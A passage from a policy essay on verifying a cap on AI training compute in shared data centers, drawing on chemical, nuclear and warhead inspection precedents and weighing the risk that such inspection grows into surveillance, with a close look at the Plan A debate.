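| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections that states accept | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last cell a dead zone. They expect AI to end up there too, and suggest that governments may do better to restrict the use of such technologies than their possession.

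Rented AI chips seem to belong there if an agreement covers every use of them. A chip looks the same in training and inference, and a customer can switch between the two as quickly as it can load a program. The invented site also has high integration, because machines in the same building hold medical scans, government documents and trade secrets.

A compute cap improves the first score because it bans only very large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for days or weeks. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from most civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy until it succeeded. They would keep its training clusters separate from chips that run military AI. They concede that their argument weakens if developers can spread such a project over many sites or make its runs much smaller. The argument also doesn't apply to shared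 buildings, where integration stays high however large the banned run is. A high cap combined with separate sites would move the chips out of the dead zone, but a full training pause enforced in shared buildings would leave them in it.

### Managed access at chemical plants

Inspections of chemical plants raise a similar problem, since the same equipment can make pesticides or poison gas. During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. One result is managed access, which lets a state restrict what inspectors see during a challenge inspection. A member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state that it suspects of a violation, and the inspected state has to let the team in.

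| What the host of a chemical inspection may do | Counterpart in a data center | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove papers and cover displays or equipment | Cover customers' names on racks and screens | The main secrets are in memory, where nobody sees them anyway |
| Log off computers and switch off data displays | Log out of customers' accounts | Switching off the chips would stop the work that inspectors came to check |
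| Limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present | Report only whether a job was training | A chemical has a fixed structure, but training takes many forms |
| Let inspectors pick a number of buildings at random | Let them pick racks or recorded jobs | A rack may run a different job an hour later |
| Admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Let one person read the code | A visitor remembers part of a factory, but a copied file is complete |

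In return, a host that covers a tank or closes a room must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the tank or room has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover, or let the inspectors look in from the doorway. This duty would work well in a data center. The ministry could refuse to open its documents, but it would then have to offer an alternative, such as repeating the job on harmless text.

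The timetable for challenge inspections would be too slow for data centers. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the border to let them into the site, while the two sides negotiate access. Chemical residues can survive that delay, but a chip's memory holds only its current work. In 108 hours, the AI developer's 14,000 chips could do 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations at peak speed, more than half the cap in the earlier examples. Managed access to a data center would therefore have to rely on records from before the visit. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure is also less proven than its age suggests.

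### Confidential records at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites all year round and collects a lot of other people's confidential information. Its 1972 model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons requires the agency to request only the minimum information it needs, and to let only staff who need specific information for their safeguards duties see it. The agency may give its Board of Governors what the Board needs to do its job, and may publish summaries of information about nuclear material if the countries concerned agree. Otherwise it may not pass the information to any state, organization or person. A country can also reject a proposed inspector.

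The Board has 35 member governments, so a finding serious enough to reach it also reaches some of the inspected country's rivals. Journalists have regularly obtained the agency's restricted reports on Iran soon after Board members received them. In 2015 the Associated Press published a draft of a confidential arrangement for checking Parchin, an Iranian military site. In 2012 hackers took the contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts from an old IAEA server and put them online. These known leaks revealed more about diplomacy and people than about plant designs. That reflects fairly well on the agency, although spies who stole designs would keep the theft secret.

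Coe and Vaynman think a third party like the IAEA could in principle remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets by reporting only whether a state complies. But both sides would have to trust it, and a rival may infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the UN inspection body in Iraq.

The 1972 agreement lets a country keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can go back and examine it there. This rule is a close precedent for the sealed facility in a data center, since the AI developer's weights could stay in the building on the same terms.

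But weights are easier to exploit than a plant design. Someone who memorizes part of a centrifuge drawing still needs a factory and years of work to use it. The developer's 200 gigabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief could run the model on rented chips the same day.

Nuclear inspections also expose less information about third parties. Inspectors who measure a reactor's fuel learn nothing about the households that use its electricity, whereas the hospital's scans are inside the machines that inspectors want to check. Vaynman and Volpe recount that West German officials worried in 1967 about industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA, but accepted inspections partly because they would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Inspecting a civilian nuclear plant reveals little about a country's armed forces, but inspecting a ministry's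 chips may reveal more.

### Devices that compare warheads

American and Russian treaties have mainly limited missiles and bombers, partly because a measurement good enough to identify a warhead could also reveal its design. An information barrier can hide the measurement from inspectors. In a prototype that Britain and Norway developed, the detector's full reading stayed inside the equipment, and inspectors saw only a green or red light.

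Some barriers compare an object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors chose it at random from deployed weapons. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built one that works as follows:

1. A generator sends a short pulse of neutrons through the object to a detector. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular speeds.
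2. A circuit passes on only the signals that arrive within two agreed windows of time. The isotope of interest absorbs neutrons strongly in one window but not in the other.
3. A row of small lights displays each count as a binary number.
4. The inspector compares the counts with those from the template.

A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam for both measurements. Because the foil absorbs an unknown share of the neutrons, the inspector cannot infer the warhead's design from the counts, but identical objects still give nearly the same count. Two such counts of around 11,700 typically differ by about 150 through chance, so the sides have to agree on how large a difference to accept. In the test, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the warhead, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

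Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that it secretly stores or transmits the full reading, and the inspector fears that it will report a match no matter what it measures. An ordinary digital chip can have millions of parts about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Kowitt and colleagues instead used about 500 simple components large enough to examine one by one. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a part at the factory or in transit. They also have not worked out how to certify the detector, the cables and the power supply.

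In a data center, the template could come from the list of approved programs described earlier. This would suit the ministry's stable software but not the developer's constantly changing code. A warhead also stays the same after the inspectors leave, while a chip that matched the template may be running something else an hour later.

Data center inspectors would also find it harder to keep their equipment simple. A circuit of five hundred components can count neutrons, and a similar one could perhaps count dips in a power supply or packets on a cable. But rerunning part of a training run takes modern AI chips, which nobody can check by X-ray. The sealed facility deals with this by comparing machines from rival suppliers, which is a much more expensive way to establish trust.

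Another approach is to check the records of warheads rather than the warheads themselves. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes a "warhead passport". Whenever a warhead moves or changes status, its owner uses a cryptographic fingerprint to commit to a new entry in its own inventory, and links the entry to the previous one so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the change obeys the treaty. The fingerprints combine an American formula with a Russian one and are secure as long as either formula is. An agreement on chips could combine American and Chinese formulas in the same way, which would remove one reason for distrust.

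The proofs still depend on an accurate inventory. Perry argues that a country has strong reasons to keep one, since an error could mean a lost warhead. A data center operator who misrecords which program ran on a group of chips creates no such danger.

### Filterability

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes a standard for such arrangements that he calls filterability. Both the technology and the institution's rules should make it possible to separate the answer about compliance from all other information. The inspected party should also be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, rather than having to trust them.

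He calls it conjecture that monitoring AI chips could meet this standard against a state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but no rule for inspectors can limit what a rival adds to the answers from its own satellites and spies.

Daley also describes a cycle that better technology could make worse. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, and their demands increase the fear of espionage. In early 1963, during negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Negotiators could disagree in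 the same way about how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find.

### Rules that a host could check

An agreement could write filterability into its rules, starting with a public list of the questions inspectors may ask and the answers they may receive. An answer with *m* possible values carries at most log₂ *m* bits of information. A monthly yes-or-no answer about the cap therefore carries at most 12 bits a year, while an hourly reading with 1,000 possible values could carry about 87,000. Even a few bits can reveal a release schedule, so before a question goes on the list, researchers should test what its answers could reveal, including when inspectors ask it repeatedly or combine the answers with public data. Publishing the list would also let the hospital see what inspectors can ask about its chips.

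The inspection devices would log every query, along with its time, the chips involved and the answer. Each entry would contain a fingerprint of the one before it, and both sides would hold copies, so neither could remove a query undetected. An auditor could tell the hospital whether any query had involved its 60 chips. The hospital might have to wait some months, because recent entries would reveal what the inspectors suspect.

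Deletion dates can be enforced only for data that stays on site, because a rival state could keep a copy of anything it received. The devices might erase sensor readings after a day and customers' originals once the period for challenges ends. The operator could ensure the data is gone by wiping or destroying the memory.

The host also needs the right to inspect the inspectors' equipment. Suppose the inspector brings 20 identical power meters to the invented site and the operator picks 10 at random to take apart. If 5 of the 20 contain a hidden transmitter, the chance that the operator picks none of them is under 2 percent. If only one contains a transmitter, the operator has a 50 percent chance of missing it, so a single altered meter remains a serious risk. A transmitter would be easier to recognize in meters made of common parts, since both sides could buy the parts and build their own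 meters for comparison.

Governments would need to test such rules before relying on them. Daley wants tests with agreed threats, disclosed funding and independent replication. If the methods are too sensitive to publish, a panel that both sides trust would run the tests. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing that companies, chip makers and independent scientists could begin unofficially, before governments have fixed their positions.

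## How inspection could grow into surveillance of computation

Query logs and deletion rules protect customers only as long as governments respect them. Many critics of AI inspection worry less about an agreement's early years than about later ones, when the meters, registers and archives are already in place and could be put to other uses. The equipment might collect more than its mandate allows. Tax offices, police or intelligence agencies might obtain the records, perhaps because a government compels operators or inspectors to share them. The agreement might expand each year to cover smaller customers and prohibit more kinds of work. Inspectors who could at first only observe might gain the power to halt workloads.

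### Equipment that can see more than it reports

The recorder at the edge of the hypothetical site handles every packet but passes on only fingerprints. If the packets are readable, a different program on the same device could pass on their text. Cost would be unlikely to prevent this. Cankaya estimates that taps on a data center's outside connections cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the site, and that taps on the links between chips cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $1 billion site, tapping the outside connections would cost less than $100,000.

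A central complaint about Plan A, Kokotajlo and colleagues' proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, concerns taps of this kind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the plan would give governments physical access to nearly all AI traffic in readable form. If the whole economy comes to depend on AI, as the plan expects, that access would extend to nearly everything. The plan allows services that keep no customer data. But according to the critique, it would limit the strict version of these to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, a looser, probabilistic version to 100 million, and services without such protection to 100 billion. If all three groups reached their limits, about a millionth of the computing capacity would offer strict privacy.

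The critique is right that inspectors' promise not to look is weak protection when their device would let them. But the danger depends on the device's design. A recorder can fingerprint traffic even if the customer has encrypted it, while a meter that reads the main power supply twice a second cannot become a wiretap, whoever controls it. Negotiators should therefore prefer instruments that cannot detect customers' secrets to instruments that can but are set not to report them. If a foreign inspector secretly changed a device, the operator's own copy of its output would expose the change, but that copy would not help customers if the operator's own government had ordered it.

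### UNSCOM in Iraq

The best-known case of inspection turning into espionage comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts and much of its equipment from governments. It put cameras in Iraqi factories and sent the pictures by radio to its office in Baghdad.

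In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to collect intelligence for itself. In March The Washington Post added that American technicians who installed and maintained the camera network had hidden antennas in it. The antennas had intercepted Iraqi military communications for about three years without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. The US government denied that it had used UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi regime. Intelligence for finding weapons was hard to separate from intelligence for undermining the regime, because some of the organizations that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein.

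The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, so the reports did not end the inspections. But Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made it much harder to argue that UNSCOM should return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments. They did not enter Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM's inspectors left.

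At a data center, whoever repairs the meters and recorders would be in the same position as those technicians. Taking apart a random sample of devices before installation would not reveal something a technician added a year later, so the operator would also have to examine replacement parts. In Iraq, one government's spying ended the inspections for every government that relied on them.

### Records, police and home governments

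A register of chip-hours would interest a tax office, which could compare a start-up's computing use with its declared income. Police might ask who ran a certain model on a certain night. An intelligence agency would want the archive of conversations that operators keep so that inspectors can rerun a sample.

Some designs that protect customers from foreign inspectors increase the risk of domestic surveillance. The design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, for example, gives a foreign inspector only fingerprints of the data, but the readable originals stay in a building that a local court can order the operator to open.

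Readers of the LessWrong critique disagreed about how much this would add to what governments can already do. One pointed out that the US government can in theory watch all conversations with commercial models on large servers. Another replied that it can compel companies to disclose recorded conversations only when it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing, and that access through hardware would be a substantial escalation. The archive of conversations seems to matter at least as much as the hardware. A chatbot service that deletes conversations at once has almost nothing to hand over today, even under a court order. The invented service would have 365 billion answers to hand over after a year of full recording.

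A law could forbid the use of inspection records in tax cases and criminal trials. This would restrain officials who need a court to accept their evidence, but would do little to restrain an intelligence agency that never goes to court. Keeping only the sampled answers would protect customers better because it would leave little to take. Customers could also hold the keys to their own records.

Governments can put pressure on inspectors too. An inspector from a rival state's agency will report to that agency. An employee of an international body still has a home country, and perhaps a family and a career to return to, so making inspectors UN employees, as UNMOVIC did, solved only part of the problem. Inspectors cannot hand over what they never learned, which is a good reason to have a sealed device do the matching and report only yes or no.

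### The falling threshold

The routes described so far involve somebody breaking or changing the rules. Inspection could also spread while everyone follows the original purpose faithfully, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If the number of operations needed shrinks by a factor of *g* each year, a cap that starts at *T₀* has to fall after *t* years to

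T = T₀ / gᵗ

in order to stop the same models. With a threefold improvement each year, a cap of 10²⁵ must fall to 10²⁵/27, or about 4 × 10²³, after three years. With a sixfold improvement it must fall to 10²⁵/216, or about 5 × 10²².

Nobody knows the rate precisely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Its range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. Sixfold is high but not absurd, especially since Epoch AI's data ended in 2023 and did not cover the recent growth of reinforcement learning. Some of the gains may also appear only in very large runs, in which case small customers would matter less than the formula implies.

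After three years, the equivalent cap would be 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations at the slow end of Epoch AI's range and 7 × 10²² at the fast end, a difference of about 25 times. Officials who wanted to inspect more customers could defend the lower figure in good faith.

The next table shows how the scope would widen if inspectors visited every 90 days, considered each customer separately and assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip.

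| Cap | Reached at threefold a year | Reached at sixfold a year | Chips that could reach the cap in 90 days | Who enters the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | At the start | At the start | 1,286 | Ministry, AI developer and owner of the idle chips |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 year | 7 months | 429 | University, with 900 chips |
| 3.7 × 10²³ | 3 years | 22 months | 48 | Hospital, with 60 chips |
| 4.6 × 10²² | 4.9 years | 3 years | 6 | Anyone with a single eight-chip server |
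| 2.6 × 10²¹ | 7.5 years | 4.6 years | One-third of a chip | Anyone with one high-end gaming processor |

The last row exaggerates the practical danger, because a gaming processor has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. But inspectors could no longer clear an owner by counting chips. Falling prices would also bring more people into scope. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a price of $40,000 for an H100 and says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year. On those figures, enough chips to reach the original cap in 90 days cost about $51 million. Three years later, enough chips to reach the equivalent cap in the same time would cost about $660,000 if progress were threefold a year, or $82,000 if it were sixfold.

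Governments could leave the cap where it is. If training efficiency triples each year, a legal run of 10²⁵ operations in three years would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ today, so the agreement would slow developers without stopping them at any fixed level of capability. This may be good enough for a government that mainly wants time to prepare, and it avoids extending inspection to the hospital's computation.

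In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports its forecasters' estimate that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. But he writes that no such agreement can work if training a dangerous model ever takes only the hardware of an academic laboratory, since anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He adds that stopping technical progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. The plan therefore treats the agreement as temporary and aims to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

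Setting an end date is a sensible protection against this kind of growth, and more candid than promising that the scope will never widen. But the agreement would come up for renewal when the equivalent cap was at its lowest and the case for looking inside small laboratories was stronger than it had ever been.

### A longer list of prohibited work

The agreement could also come to prohibit more kinds of work. For example, in Plan A's scenario for 2031, which *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes, a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want to ban the method. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and both countries then prohibit it.

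The ban may well be wise, since safety tests before release are less informative if a model can gain new abilities afterwards. But it restricts what customers compute, so inspectors or a trusted program would have to examine code. If the agreement adds one such method every year or two, inspection would gradually expand from counting chips to reviewing research.

The critique's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for these decisions beyond the bargaining power of the countries involved. One of the plan's writers replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea, but that even a loose arrangement in which research is open to public view improves on the present. That seems too lax for this particular risk. An agreement could list the prohibited methods, require each legislature to approve additions, and let every addition lapse after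 a few years unless renewed. A real drawback is that dangerous methods would sometimes stay legal for months while politicians argued.

Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after 2030. Customers who wanted the newest models would then have to use them in inspected data centers, which would make every other form of surveillance more valuable. The same writer conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with many more chips running services that keep no data. If so, the ban and the limit on those chips seem the obvious provisions to give up.

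### From watching to halting

An inspector who can only observe must persuade someone else to act, which takes time and gives those being inspected a chance to explain. Remote shutdown removes that delay. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warned in 2024 that controls built into chips could let a third party monitor and modify what the chips do. According to Astral Codex Ten, the chips under Plan A would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

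Besides the risk that surveillance might expose a scan, the hospital faces a new kind of risk. A shutdown would stop its tumor detector while patients are waiting, possibly over a dispute in which the hospital had no part.

Shutdown systems can differ greatly in how much they concentrate power, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in comments that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Plan A would let any one of a few governments stop everyone's chips, including its own. Buterin considers this a big improvement on a system that lets its holder disable selected opponents and exempt itself. A government could hardly use an all-or-nothing switch to punish one newspaper or university.

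A country could still use the shutdown switch to threaten another country. The LessWrong critique points out that a country whose economy depends less on AI chips would lose less from a general shutdown, and might gain an advantage by causing one. It also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because radar can show that missiles are on their way, while a warning about a dangerous AI project would probably rest on the judgment of experts who often disagree.

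Requiring approval in advance is a step between watching computation and halting it. The list of approved programs described earlier lets an inspector recognize a program by its fingerprint. A single software update might be enough to prevent the chips from starting any program that is not on the list. The list would then become a licensing system, and the university would need permission for each new version of its simulation.

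Hardware can separate the power to observe workloads from the power to block them. A fiber splitter that copies light to a recorder cannot block a workload, while a processor in the data path can. If negotiators want only observation, they should choose devices that can only observe. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware, which is a reasonable second-best if a government insists on having that power. This works only if the parties are independent of each other, as the holders of attestation keys must be for joint signing.

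### The dispute over Plan A

Critics called Plan A authoritarian soon after it was published in July 2026. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, wrote that its restrictions violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He granted that the plan was meant to limit state power, but called the result "a recipe for authoritarianism", as *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* records. Others spoke of a global panopticon, a prison in which a guard can see any inmate at any time.

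Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that governments regulate many industries this way without anyone noticing a dystopia. His main example is addictive medicines such as Xanax. The factories that produce these medicines and the pharmacies that sell them register and submit to inspections, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He expects prices to rise by perhaps a few percent and the industry to become about as annoying to work in as the most heavily regulated ones.

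This is a good answer to the objection that registering chip factories and large data centers is oppressive in itself, since the hospital would barely notice either requirement. Alexander also acknowledges that enforcing a rule can do more damage than the rule, and cites the police raids and street searches that followed the ban on cocaine.

Xanax is a fair example of regulation that leaves most people alone, but the comparison is less reassuring about records. American prescription databases began as a way to prevent overdoses and fraud. Police and federal drug agents have also used them in investigations, and some states let police search them without a warrant.

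Alexander only partly addresses the falling threshold. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and argues that nobody could organize that unnoticed. This is convincing for the most advanced models of the day, but for a model of fixed capability, threefold progress each year would reduce the share to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent within three years. Plan A recognizes a related danger, that production of consumer devices might double. It would then consider a trading system for consumer chips or a redesign that makes them unable to train AI. Alexander says that at present growth rates the doubling would not happen until the mid-2030s.

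The reply's comparison to drug regulation barely addresses remote shutdown. A drug regulator can close a factory, but the owner can appeal to a court in the same country, and no foreign government can close every factory at once. Drug inspection also has no equivalent of an optical tap, since an inspector who counts pills does not install equipment that carries patients' conversations.

Buterin observes that the two sides make very different assumptions about how AI will develop, so part of their dispute is not about surveillance. If AI develops like an ordinary technology, Plan A's restrictions impose heavy burdens for little benefit. If superintelligence is likely by 2030, doing nothing also puts freedom at risk, because whoever controls such a system could hold enormous power. Mowshowitz adds that critics who reject the plan should describe an alternative that would work in the second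 case. That demand is fair, but an archive of conversations would be just as risky if critics met it.

### Guardrails, and the risk of too little inspection

The Institute for Progress, an American research organization, offers a test that does not depend on settling that argument. Its guest post on the blog Noahpinion, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), proposes five criteria for any policy adopted under uncertainty. The policy should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if the feared risks turn out to be small. It should also not put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulatory apparatus "that is likely to be misused", for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

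Their recommendations include faster development of verification technology, so they clearly don't think inspection is bound to be misused. But the criterion is demanding when applied to each device separately. A power meter that reports only a label would probably pass. A year's archive of readable conversations would fail, and so would a switch that lets one government cut off selected customers. A register of customers might pass if it covered a few dozen companies and fail if it covered every laboratory with a server.

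The guardrails that Baker and colleagues recommend deal with some routes better than others. Careful vetting of taps and sensors, along with technology that preserves confidentiality, addresses equipment that collects too much, and requiring approval from several parties addresses shutdown. Their limit on scope, to thousands of chips over several months, is more fragile. A thousand chips at peak speed do 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. If governments lowered the cap to 4 × 10²³ operations, far fewer chips could exceed it, and governments would have to give up either the limit on scope or the cap. None of these guardrails does much against a home government that can give orders to the operator.

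Even Gloria Z, who favors inspections that leave customers' data unread, counts the loss of personal privacy "for the sake of – or under the guise of – AI governance" among the worst ways such governance could fail.

Too little inspection is also dangerous. Operators already hold detailed records about their customers, and a government with its own data centers can already use AI to watch its citizens. Without outside checks, a company could exceed the cap or a ministry could train a powerful model in secret, and the public would have to take their word that they hadn't. One of Plan A's writers argues in the LessWrong discussion that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how they used it. Nobody can test this prediction in advance, and it depends on governments obeying the plan's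 transparency rules.

Rivals that cannot inspect each other's data centers would also keep spying on them. An intelligence agency does not publish the questions it asks or let a host take its devices apart, and the hospital will never receive a log showing whether anyone looked at its chips.
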